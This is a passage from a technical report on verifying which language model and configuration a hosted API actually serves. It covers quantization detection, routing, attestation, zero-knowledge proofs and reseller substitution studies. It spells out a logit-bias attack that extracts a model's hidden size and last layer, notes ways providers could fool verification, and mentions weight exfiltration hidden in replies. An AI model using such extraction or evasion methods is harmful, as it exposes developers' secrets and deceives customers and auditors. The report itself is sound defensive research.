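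On one prompt *q* was 0.42, so 72 requests would give a 95 percent chance of exposing a provider that quantized a tenth of its responses. On another prompt *q* was only 0.06, too close to the false-alarm rate to be useful.

Providers could make detection easier by cooperating. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor trains a small add-on for each model that puts a secret statistical pattern into the summaries of its reasoning. With false alarms held to 1 percent, the auditor recognised 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three small models at least 91 percent of the time. On a fourth model, it caught the 8-bit version between 4 and 45 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Rewriting the summaries hid some swaps, and the most successful forgery passed 63 percent of the time. A provider could also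 evade the check by writing the summary with one model and the answer with another.

All the outside tests have trouble separating quantization from other differences between hosts. A test that tolerates honest differences will also tolerate quantization, because many honest hosts quantize, and one sensitive enough to detect quantization will also react to a new compiler or a different chip. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensitive test that repeatedly requests a single token and tracks the average log probability of each candidate, which is enough to detect one step of further training. Hourly checks for more than four months found 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 endpoints, and none at the 19 run by OpenAI. The test can't distinguish a change to the model from a change to the machine running it.

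The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A customer who had detected one of these changes would likewise have known that something had happened but not whether it mattered.

### Routing and fallback

Providers route requests to different models for several reasons, and some providers tell customers much more about it than others. OpenAI's help text, quoted in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), describes a router in ChatGPT that chooses between efficient chat models and reasoning models according to the context. This kind of routing matches the model to the task and also saves money, because easy questions don't occupy an expensive model.

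In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the developer Simon Willison (2025) that sensitive or emotional messages might go to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for them. The router switched models for one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI had earlier described such routing as a safeguard for moments of acute distress, which is a narrower purpose.

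Paying users were angry that they could not turn the router off or easily see when it switched models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. One user in the forum thread claimed to have screenshots of ordinary prompts going to GPT-5, and concluded that OpenAI was doing it to save resources. Neither the user nor OpenAI could show whether that was the motive, but a record attached to each message would at least have settled which model answered.

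A provider can also change the model itself without changing its name. On October 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI announced and explained the change, and few people would object to it, but a researcher comparing the model's behaviour in September and October would have been studying two different models.

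These cases come from a consumer app, where users often don't choose a model. On an API the customer normally names one, so a switch is a bigger departure from what they asked for. The best-documented cases from 2026 are the safety fallbacks described earlier, from Codex to GPT-5.2 and from Fable to Opus 4.8, which the customer can see. Retired models are another source of switches. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. It used prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied, because even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie.

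One of the eight had a public explanation. On January 29, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model, and recorded this in its changelog. The replacement was twice the size, so the host was probably not trying to save money. But the changelog entry would have had no effect on a program that kept requesting the old name. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that two other hosts made a similar swap of a DeepSeek model that month.

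Routing by load is the hardest kind to document, since it leaves no trace once demand falls. In a September 2025 report quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers had reason to ask about this, because the quality of Claude's answers had been lower for several weeks.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's report blamed three overlapping faults. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, summarises them:

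- A routing error connected with the context window, the amount of text a model can take in, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on August 25–28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A hidden bug in the compiler for those chips affected the choice of tokens in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

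Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints hard to interpret. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial copy of the report, the corrupted answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text. With the routing error, once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so a few customers could get poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

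Nobody at Anthropic had decided to make the answers worse. But an accident and a secret cost-saving measure look much the same to a customer, and Anthropic could offer only its word and a detailed explanation. Verification could help an honest provider in this position by giving it evidence to support its denial.

### A list of permitted configurations

A provider that wants to keep quantizing and routing could publish a list of every configuration it may use under a given model name, then state with each response which one it used. The list for an imaginary model might look like this:

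| Entry | Weights | KV cache | Chips and software | When the provider may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16-bit | 16-bit | NVIDIA, version 41 | Any time |
| B | 8-bit | 8-bit | NVIDIA, version 41 | Any time |
| C | 8-bit | 16-bit | Google TPU, version 17 | Any time |
| D | 4-bit | 8-bit | NVIDIA, version 41 | When the service is overloaded, at a lower price |
| E | A weaker model, 8-bit | 8-bit | NVIDIA, version 41 | When a safety classifier flags the request |

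It would work as follows:

1. For each entry, the provider hashes the weights, the serving software, the settings, the system prompt and the filters. It publishes the hashes with a plain description, in a public log that it can add to but cannot rewrite.
2. The router picks an entry for each request. The machine that answers adds the entry's label to the response and signs both.
3. The customer's software checks that the entry was on the list at that moment and that the customer accepts it. A bank might accept only A, while a company sorting its email might accept anything except E.
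4. The provider backs up the label with evidence. This can be an attestation sent with the response, or a committed record that an auditor can later select for re-execution or proof.

The last step is essential. Without it, the label is just another statement from the provider, like the model name in an ordinary response.

Guan's proposal for signed receipts includes two parts of such a scheme. A customer can mark the evidence as required, and a service that can't supply it must then return an error instead of an ordinary response. Software allowed to rewrite the request, for instance by adding a system prompt, can sign a receipt for the change so that the customer's software doesn't treat the change as tampering.

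The scheme allows quantization. A provider that moves from A to B can still fit 358 conversations instead of 97, and can still prove what it served. Most current zero-knowledge proofs depend on quantization. The provider can also still route requests, including falling back to a cheaper version when traffic is heavy. But it can't bill for A, serve D and let the customer assume it was A.

A dishonest provider might make the list too broad to be meaningful and hide a small model among the permitted versions of the flagship. For a closed model, an auditor with access to the weights would have to confirm the descriptions. But the labels make outside testing much more powerful. Mixing versions defeated the statistical test because the tester could not tell which responses came from the same version. With labels, a tester can collect 200 responses marked D, compare them with 200 marked A, and publish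 how much worse D is.

The list would have helped with two of Anthropic's three faults. If it distinguished between server types, the misrouted requests would have come back with the wrong label, and anyone counting labels on August 31 would have seen it on up to 16 percent of Sonnet 4 responses. If the measurement covered the TPU setting, the wrong setting would have matched no entry, and customers' software would have rejected the answers on the first day. The list would have missed the compiler bug, because the machines were presumably running the compiler that Anthropic had approved, and a hash can't show whether a compiler works. Re-executing the same responses on another type of chip would have been more likely to find the bug.

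### Updates, emergency fixes and new chips

Every change to the serving software changes its hash. In the table, four of the five entries use version 41, so an update to version 42 requires four new entries. The provider builds and tests the update as usual, publishes the entries and then gradually moves its servers over while both versions are on the list. The hashes of the weights stay the same. If the provider converts the weights to a new format, it has to hash them again, which would take about ten minutes for 400 gigabytes at the speed Tinfoil reported for Kimi K2. A provider that relies on zero-knowledge proofs also needs a new commitment.

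Outside monitoring gives a rough idea of how often a change visibly affects the output. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while eight of 53 endpoints changing in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year. A provider may well update its software every week without affecting the output, so the list would grow faster than that, but a program can create the entries with each release.

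An emergency fix is harder, especially if the provider has to get the change approved rather than just publish it. Publishing a hash takes minutes, but waiting for an auditor to approve the new version could take days, which is too long while customers are receiving corrupted text. A sensible rule would let the provider publish and deploy at once and have the auditor review the change afterwards. Returning to an earlier version would need no new entry if that version is still on the list. Anthropic fixed the corrupted output on September 2 with a rollback. It began repairing its routing error on September 4, and the fix took until September 18 to reach every platform, so a few minutes for publication would have made little difference.

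When a provider fixes a security flaw, it also has to remove the vulnerable version from the list, and customers' software has to receive the updated list quickly. Otherwise, an attacker could keep using a machine that still passes the check. A customer that accepts only versions it has reviewed would lose service until it had reviewed the replacement. Most customers would probably prefer to accept any listed version that meets a general condition, such as weights of at least 8 bits.

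Adding a new type of chip takes the most work. The provider usually has to adapt the software and sometimes the weights, and the new chip rounds differently, so an auditor who re-executes responses needs matching hardware or a program that imitates it. If the chip can't produce attestations, the provider has to rely on later checks for every response from it. The provider should note this in the list so that customers who need evidence before acting on an answer can avoid that entry. A provider can still buy the chip, but these requirements make running one model on several kinds of hardware at once more expensive.

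### The provider's case for discretion

Providers would object that they need discretion during incidents, even if publishing a hash is easy on an ordinary day. When three faults overlap and each looks different on each platform, engineers don't know which change will help. They try something on a small share of the traffic, watch the results, undo it and try something else, perhaps dozens of times in a night. Each attempt is a new configuration, and requiring it to go through another system first adds a step when delay does the most harm. That system can also break.

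If the signing system breaks, the provider can stop serving, which cuts off every customer, including those who never look at the evidence. Or it can keep serving without evidence, but then a dishonest provider could claim a breakdown whenever it wanted to cheat. A contract could limit the damage by allowing a small share of responses to go unverified, as long as they are clearly marked. An allowance of 0.1 percent would cover about 43 minutes of steady traffic in a 30-day month. A dishonest provider could save money on at most one response in a thousand, so it would have little reason to cheat. But a serious outage can last for hours, and a provider that kept serving throughout would exceed the allowance and owe a penalty.

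Heavy load raises a similar problem. If a data centre fails at the busiest hour, the provider may be able to keep going by moving requests to other chips, shrinking the cache or using a smaller model. Most customers would prefer a slightly worse answer to an error message, and few would want to be consulted at that moment. The scheme allows these changes only if the provider has planned for them beforehand, as with entry D. Customers with the strictest conditions would lose service first. They would have chosen those conditions, though some might not realise the consequence until the first outage.

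Both arguments are good reasons to let a provider act first and explain later, but they are weaker reasons for never explaining. Once the provider has restored service, it can still publish what it ran in the meantime. Customers of Lambda and Nebius would have learned more from a late log entry than the researchers learned by asking.

The argument from safety, by contrast, supports lasting secrecy. An attacker who sees the label change to E learns exactly which prompts set off the classifier, and can reword the request until the label stays at A. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted this risk for the fallbacks they make visible, but a provider might reasonably want to keep some defences hidden.

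The list can include hidden defences if the filter is treated as part of the configuration. Entry A would then mean "these weights with this filter", and the label would be the same whether or not the filter had acted. Even Anthropic's original plan for Fable, which involved silently degrading certain answers, could have been listed this way. Customers would know that the filter existed and was the same for everyone served under entry A, but not whether it had altered a particular answer. The provider could not add a special rule for one customer without changing the hash, unless the rule was in the filter's code from the start. Someone outside the company would have to read the code to rule that out.

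## Keeping model weights and serving code secret

Closed-model providers don't want outsiders to read their serving code, and they guard their weights even more closely. Many also don't disclose how their models are built. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) points out that OpenAI left even GPT-4's size out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. This secrecy rules out some methods of verifiable serving but hardly affects others.

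### What each method reveals, and to whom

Re-execution reveals the most, because it requires the model's weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as TOPLOC as unsuitable for proprietary models for this reason. A provider could give an auditor a copy of the weights, but every extra copy increases the risk of theft. The auditor could instead run the checks on a machine in the provider's building and take away only the results, but would need some assurance that the provider had not tampered with the machine.

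Some faster proofs reveal parts of the computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, in tests that included Llama-2-7B. The provider commits to a record of the computation and then opens a few entries along randomly chosen paths. The checker sees those entries, and presumably needs the weights that connect them to confirm that one follows from another. A single check would reveal very little of a model with seven billion weights, but a provider that answered thousands of checks from strangers would have to worry about how much they revealed in total.

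A full zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from everyone, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) recommends it to model owners for that reason. But the proof usually exposes the architecture, including how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. Guo and colleagues describe the standard setting as a public function with private inputs. The customer's software needs the equations it is checking, and anyone who has those equations can work out the architecture. A provider could commit to the equations too and keep them secret, but then somebody would have to confirm that they describe a language model and not a program that approves any answer.

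Attestation gives the customer only hashes, and nobody can recover the code or the weights from a hash. However, the customer learns very little from a hash of secret code, since software that matches its hash can still send requests to another model. To rule this out, someone has to read the code, build it and obtain the same hash.

| Method | What it reveals about the model | Who has to see the secrets |
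|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature on a response | Nothing beyond the name | Nobody |
| Attestation | Hashes of the code and weights | Whoever reviews the code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Usually the architecture | Whoever confirms what the commitment stands for |
| Opening parts of a recorded computation | Some internal values, probably some weights | The checker |
| Re-execution | Everything | Whoever reruns the model |
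| Token probabilities, under the API rules of early 2024 | The hidden size and the last layer | Nobody |

### The leak through token probabilities

Carlini and colleagues discovered the leak in the last row at about the same time as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. It comes from the model's final step. By then the model has reduced the text to a list *g* of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden size. It multiplies this list by a matrix *E*, its last layer, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

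*z* = *E* × *g*

A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* is only a few thousand, so the scores cannot vary freely. If *h* were 2, for example, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists. An outsider can therefore find *h* by collecting lists from random prompts and counting how many it takes before each new one is a combination of earlier ones.

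Carlini and colleagues tested this on open models. With Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent lists rose with each prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's hidden size. For five of six models, the estimate was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757, and the model turned out to use only 757 of its 768 dimensions. The lists also reveal *E*, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

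No commercial API returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens, a setting called logit bias. The attack combined the two:

1. The attacker sends a prompt and notes the likeliest next token, *r*.
2. The attacker sends the prompt again with a large bias *B* on four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside *r*.
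3. The API returns the log probabilities *y* of all five. For each of the four tokens, *z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*.
4. The attacker repeats this with four more tokens until the list is long enough.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on its live models. Finding the hidden size of ada, an older model, cost $1, and extracting its whole last layer cost $4. Finding the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the results and asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 sizes. Finlayson and colleagues initially estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size at 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that errors had inflated the estimate and that the true size was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two. From that they inferred that about seven billion weights were active for each token.

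The part that leaked, the last layer, is small. In LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, it contains 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the last one. But the hidden size alone helps a competitor guess how big a model is.

The leak was useful to customers because the space that a model's scores occupy works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues showed that output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M matched that checkpoint's signature and not those of the checkpoints before or after it. If the scores change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the whole space changes, the provider has probably retrained all of it. The test would not have identified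 steering of the kind Anthropic planned for Fable, which would have changed the scores within the same space. Finlayson and colleagues still urged providers to treat the leak as a feature, since it let outsiders audit a model without seeing its weights.

### What the APIs return now

OpenAI and Google instead changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing only the probabilities would not have been enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias step by step until the token becomes the top choice, and the bias needed reveals its score. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that having to do this would raise the price of mapping the space from $512 to $16,384 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing logit bias would have stopped every attack they knew of, but customers have legitimate uses for that setting, such as blocking unwanted words.

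On newer models, providers often withhold the probabilities too. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Google's Gemini models as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. About a year later, a developer called J_Kvt asked on Google's forum why they had disappeared (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the API intentionally no longer returned them for 3.x models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its interface for OpenAI-style requests ignores the settings for log probabilities and logit bias.

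Whether OpenAI provides log probabilities varies by model. A developer thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support them. Users still got log probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but requests for several candidate tokens often caused a server error.

Besides protecting the architecture, providers may want to deter imitation, since full probabilities make it easier to train an imitation of a model. The restrictions have made outside checking harder, because tests that track log probabilities to detect silent changes cannot run on an API that returns none. A provider that wanted to help auditors could return the top few probabilities and remove logit bias. That combination would have been safe from the attacks known in 2024.

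### A commitment to a secret model

Suppose a provider releases an imaginary closed model called Heron in January. It combines the weights *W* with a random number *r* and publishes the commitment

*c* = Hash(*W*, *r*)

The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the weights. Without it, someone who suspected that Heron was a renamed open-weight model could hash the public files and compare the result with *c*. Once *c* is published, each response comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the weights match it.

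In June, a customer's software checks a response against *c*, and the check passes. The customer now knows that Heron's weights are the same as in January. If the provider had retrained the model in April, it would have had to publish a new commitment.

An outside evaluator may have tested Heron for dangerous abilities in December and published a reassuring report, but the customer still cannot tell whether the provider trained the model further before computing *c*. The customer also cannot tell whether the weights are stored at 16 bits or at 4, because a typical commitment is 32 bytes long either way. And, as with any commitment to secret weights, *c* might be a commitment to a much smaller model.

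### Linking the commitment to an evaluation

An evaluator can close the first of these gaps by printing *c* in the report. If Heron's API is verifiable, the evaluator needs no special access to do this, because each test answer comes with a proof and the evaluator can check that every proof matches *c*. A customer then only has to compare two short strings. The commitment should also cover the system prompt and filters, or the provider could use different ones for the evaluator than for everyone else.

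The provider itself could also prove a test score. A multiple-choice question needs only one output token, and FlashProve proves one token by default. At about 0.8 cents per proof, a test with 14,000 questions would cost roughly $110. The proofs would show what the committed model scored, but not whether the provider had trained it on the questions.

Someone has to look at the files to establish the size and precision. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could visit the provider, hash the weights with *r*, and publish a signed statement that *c* stands for 400 billion weights at 16 bits. Hashing those 800 gigabytes at Tinfoil's speed would take about 20 minutes. The auditor should also examine the weights' values, because a provider could round them to 4 bits and store them in a 16-bit file.

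Anthropic has pledged to embed independent evaluators and give them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of December 15, 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support such access. Evaluators with this access could compute a cryptographic commitment themselves and tie their findings to it.

A public log of commitments would stop the provider from showing one value to the evaluator and another to customers, because everyone would see the same dated list. Competitors could also use the list to work out how often the provider updates a model and how many versions it runs at once.

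### What IMMACULATE proves

Guo and colleagues published IMMACULATE in February 2026. It lets an auditor check which model a provider served, and at what precision, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the token probabilities. It works like this:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. During normal serving, it records the scores behind each choice of a token or an expert. This takes about 1 kilobyte per token. It sends the customer a commitment to the record with each reply.
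3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. As soon as a reply arrives, the auditor reveals its identity and asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same tokens and measures how far its probabilities are from the recorded ones at each step.
5. It proves that it did this correctly, and reveals only how the distances are distributed.

The distance is half the sum of the differences between two lists of probabilities. If one model gives "yes" 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, and the other gives each 50 percent, the distance is 0.1. In tests with Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of steps when the model ran at 16 bits, 1.7 percent when it ran at 8 bits, and 11 percent when an 8-billion-weight model replaced it.

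A single 8-bit reply is still hard to recognise. Across four models, the test flagged between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of them, compared with at least 42 percent of replies from a smaller model. Guo and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate at less than 1 in 100,000. Repeated audits make up for the low detection rate. Suppose a provider serves a tenth of its replies at 8 bits, and an auditor checks 3,000 replies a day and raises the alarm at the fourth failure. If each audited reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the auditor expects three failures a day and sees four or more on about 35 percent of days. The provider's chance of escaping for a month is

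0.65³⁰ ≈ 0.000002

or about two in a million.

The proof also covers the number of tokens billed. This matters for reasoning models, which write tokens that customers pay for but never see. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that overcounting is a form of model substitution, but they did not test it separately.

The abstract describes IMMACULATE as working without trusted hardware, but the prototype computes the distances in a TEE on an Intel processor. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the TEE but would require much more computation. Even with the TEE, the provider needs only a few trusted processors for the audits instead of a fleet of trusted GPUs, so it could audit models that run on chips without attestation. The audited computation takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, which is tolerable for a few thousand requests a day. The record-keeping slows normal serving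 by at most 1 percent.

The design assumes a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of its requests to save money. It would probably not catch one that targeted a few customers. The published hash has the same weakness as Heron's commitment, because someone still has to confirm that the hash belongs to the model the provider advertises.

### When secrecy favours verification

TEEs can protect weights from theft, so a provider that cares about secrecy has a reason to adopt them. Irregular and Anthropic proposed using them on a provider's own servers. The Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, extends this protection to weights that leave those servers. Some customers now insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, where the developer has no technical way to enforce its contract (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks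 AI weights to approved hardware*).

As in Red Hat's design, the machine gets the decryption key only after it passes attestation. A key broker checks the evidence against the developer's conditions, and the developer can withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, although the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Physical attacks on the hardware are a risk here too.

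The company describes the standard as protecting the model from the customer, and the evidence goes to the broker. But a provider that has already bought the hardware and set up the measurements could send customers the same evidence at little extra cost, and the evidence would reveal only hashes.

Checking a model's output can also help prevent theft of its weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifying replies as a defence against an attacker who controls a server and smuggles the weights out by hiding them in ordinary replies. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that developers would want verifiable inference to protect their models from insiders and tampering.

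In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. It now calls this work "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it sees several ways to get high assurance. Anthropic can check its own servers without revealing anything to outsiders, but customers could benefit from the same checks only if it gave them evidence that did not depend on its word.

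### Weights, architecture and code

Customers and auditors without access to secret weights can't re-run the model to check its outputs, but attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both work with hidden weights. An auditor needs to see each set of weights only once, to confirm which model the cryptographic commitment represents.

The architecture is a bigger obstacle for zero-knowledge proofs. OpenAI asked researchers to withhold a single number about GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is unlikely to publish the full equations of its flagship model. But it could use attestation instead, or a design like IMMACULATE, which treats the architecture as a private input. Such secrets are hard to keep anyway, though publishing the architecture would give it to every competitor at once. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in a report on protecting algorithmic insights that a company can keep its weights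 in one place, while its technical knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

Serving code is the hardest secret to work around. It contains the techniques that make a service cheap to run, and often the filters that attackers would like to study. Anthropic redacts parts of its public safety roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid revealing its current defences to attackers, who could learn far more from its code. Yet customers need someone to read the serving code because it can degrade answers without any change to the original weights, as in the Fable case. Forethought suggests that companies publish a "system spec" for the behaviour of the whole system, alongside the usual document about the model. An auditor could read the code in confidence and check that it matches the spec.

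Reviews of the serving code would have to be repeated, because it changes much more often than the weights. A provider that updated its software every week would need 52 reviews a year. It could reduce the work by dividing the software in two. A small public program would load the weights, check their hash, limit the size of any other files, block connections to other machines and sign the replies. The secret code that runs the model efficiently would have to work within those limits. Anyone could review the public part, which would seldom need to change. This arrangement would prevent the provider from swapping in another large model. However, the secret part could still rewrite the prompt or steer the model, so the arrangement would not have exposed what Anthropic planned for Fable.

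## Customer demand and provider incentives

Hosts of open-weight models have no secret weights to protect, and attestation reduces a busy server's output by only about 3 percent, so if few of them offer it, perhaps few customers want it. Miller estimates that TEE-based hosts handle 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, which is at most 125 billion tokens a day. Most of these hosts sell privacy, so customers who pay for proof of which model they are using probably account for even less.

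### What customers buy

Use of attested hosting has grown, but so has use of AI APIs overall. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that Phala processed about 3 billion tokens through OpenRouter on July 1 and 40 billion on November 8. Over that period, its share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only from less than 0.1 percent to about 0.2 percent. Its share reached 1.4 percent on one day in September, but a few large customers could have caused that spike.

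These figures describe one marketplace, where developers go partly to compare prices. Large companies often buy directly from a provider or through a cloud company. OpenRouter also makes many of the choices itself, since its default mode picks a host by price and speed. OpenRouter's late-November listing, *Z.ai*, covers GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The endpoint with the lowest average input price carried 31 percent of the model's tokens. Endpoints where input cost less than 20 cents per million tokens, after discounts for cached text, together carried 72 percent. Instead of the default mode, customers could choose the fastest or the cheapest host, but no mode favoured hosts that could prove what they were running.

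The products that providers build for businesses also hint at what those customers ask for. OpenAI's Private Inference and Anthropic's customer-held storage both respond to worries about who can read or keep data. Miller explains that Phala uses its TEEs as evidence that it keeps its promise not to retain prompts. NEAR AI's *Confidential Inference Cloud* compares the company's service with OpenAI's and with running a model on one's own machines. It lists "provable zero data retention" and hardware-signed attestation, but has no entry for proof of which model answered. NEAR AI also resells GPT-5.2, which its model list marks as not supporting attestation.

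Privacy understandably sells better than verifiable serving. A leak can bring lawsuits, so a company's lawyers ask about privacy before signing a contract. If a provider swaps the model, the answers are usually still plausible, and the company may never notice the loss.

Customers seem to value stability. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that lists 29 hosts, in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* Older models such as Qwen2.5-72B kept some of their traffic after newer versions came out. A likely reason is that customers had already tested the old version and adjusted their prompts to it. Such customers would dislike an unannounced change, but they might not pay for evidence that none had occurred.

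### What attested answers cost

If customers valued attestation highly, attested hosts should be able to charge more. The table compares two attested hosts with Modular, an ordinary host. Phala's prices come from OpenRouter's *Phala* page, as of early November, and the others come from the hosts' own price lists. Each pair of prices is in dollars per million input and output tokens. The last column assumes three input tokens for every output token and no cached text.

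| Model | Attested host | Attested price | Modular's price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Phala | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.50 | +31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | NEAR AI | 0.15 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.50 | +25% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Phala | 1.09 / 4.60 | 0.85 / 3.50 | +30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | NEAR AI | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.14 / 0.28 | +100% |
| GLM 5.1 | Phala | 1.21 / 4.20 | 1.30 / 4.30 | −5% |
| GLM 5.3 | Phala | 0.84 / 2.64 | 1.40 / 4.40 | −40% |
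| Gemma 4 31B | NEAR AI | 0.13 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.65 | −44% |

Providers do not consistently charge a premium for attestation. Phala's price for GLM 5.3 was a 40 percent discount on $1.40 and $4.40, the price at which the model launched with a single host, according to OpenRouter. Phala's undiscounted price therefore included no premium for attestation.

Ordinary hosts also differ so much that a small premium would be hard to see. In late November, output prices across 49 GLM 5.3 endpoints ranged from $1.40 to $6.60, and 12 of the endpoints charged exactly the launch price. Li and colleagues found that prices for many models clustered near the developer's own, while speed, context length and error handling varied more. Customers can learn little from a price list about what a host is running.

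### Evidence of substitution

Researchers have tested for substitution mostly at companies that host or resell someone else's model. The best-known early study is Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, which covered 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine hosts in the summer of 2024. It compares answers from the host with answers from Meta's published weights, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. The distance between the two sources is

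(average match within the host's answers) + (average match within the reference answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

If all three averages are 30 percent, the distance is zero. If answers from different sources match at only 25 percent of positions, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision model and the 16-bit version, so hosts were not penalised for using the usual 16-bit format. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Of the nine hosts, only Fireworks and Together disclosed changes that would affect the output. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together quantized its models. Liang co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed, but the team shared no results with any provider before publication.

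A failed test does not show whether the host quantized the model, watermarked its text or made a mistake in the sampling code. These results are also more than two years old, so they don't show how the same hosts behave now. However, auditing one endpoint cost less than a dollar per set of prompts, so the expense can't be what stops most business customers from checking an open-weight model.

The most serious evidence concerns unofficial resellers, which sell access to closed models, often in countries where the developers don't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and identifies 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The team tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers with a program that recognises models from their answers, and 11 of them (46 percent)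 looked like a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3 percent of the time, which would produce fewer than one false alarm among 24 on average.

The program may be less reliable at naming the substitute. It identified the "GPT-5" sold by two resellers as GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters. But on AIME, a mathematics competition, the resellers' endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. A model that small would be very unlikely to come that close, so the resellers probably used a stronger one, at least for those questions.

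The right model can perform worse if its settings are wrong. The program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but through them the model scored about 37 percent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84 percent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. A hash of the weights would not have detected this, but an attestation that covered the settings might have.

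Paying more did not protect customers either. One reseller charged the full official price for a "GPT-5" endpoint whose answers resembled the nine-billion-weight model's, and another charged 9 percent above the official price for an endpoint that resembled Qwen2.5-7B. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict the loss of accuracy, though three resellers are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

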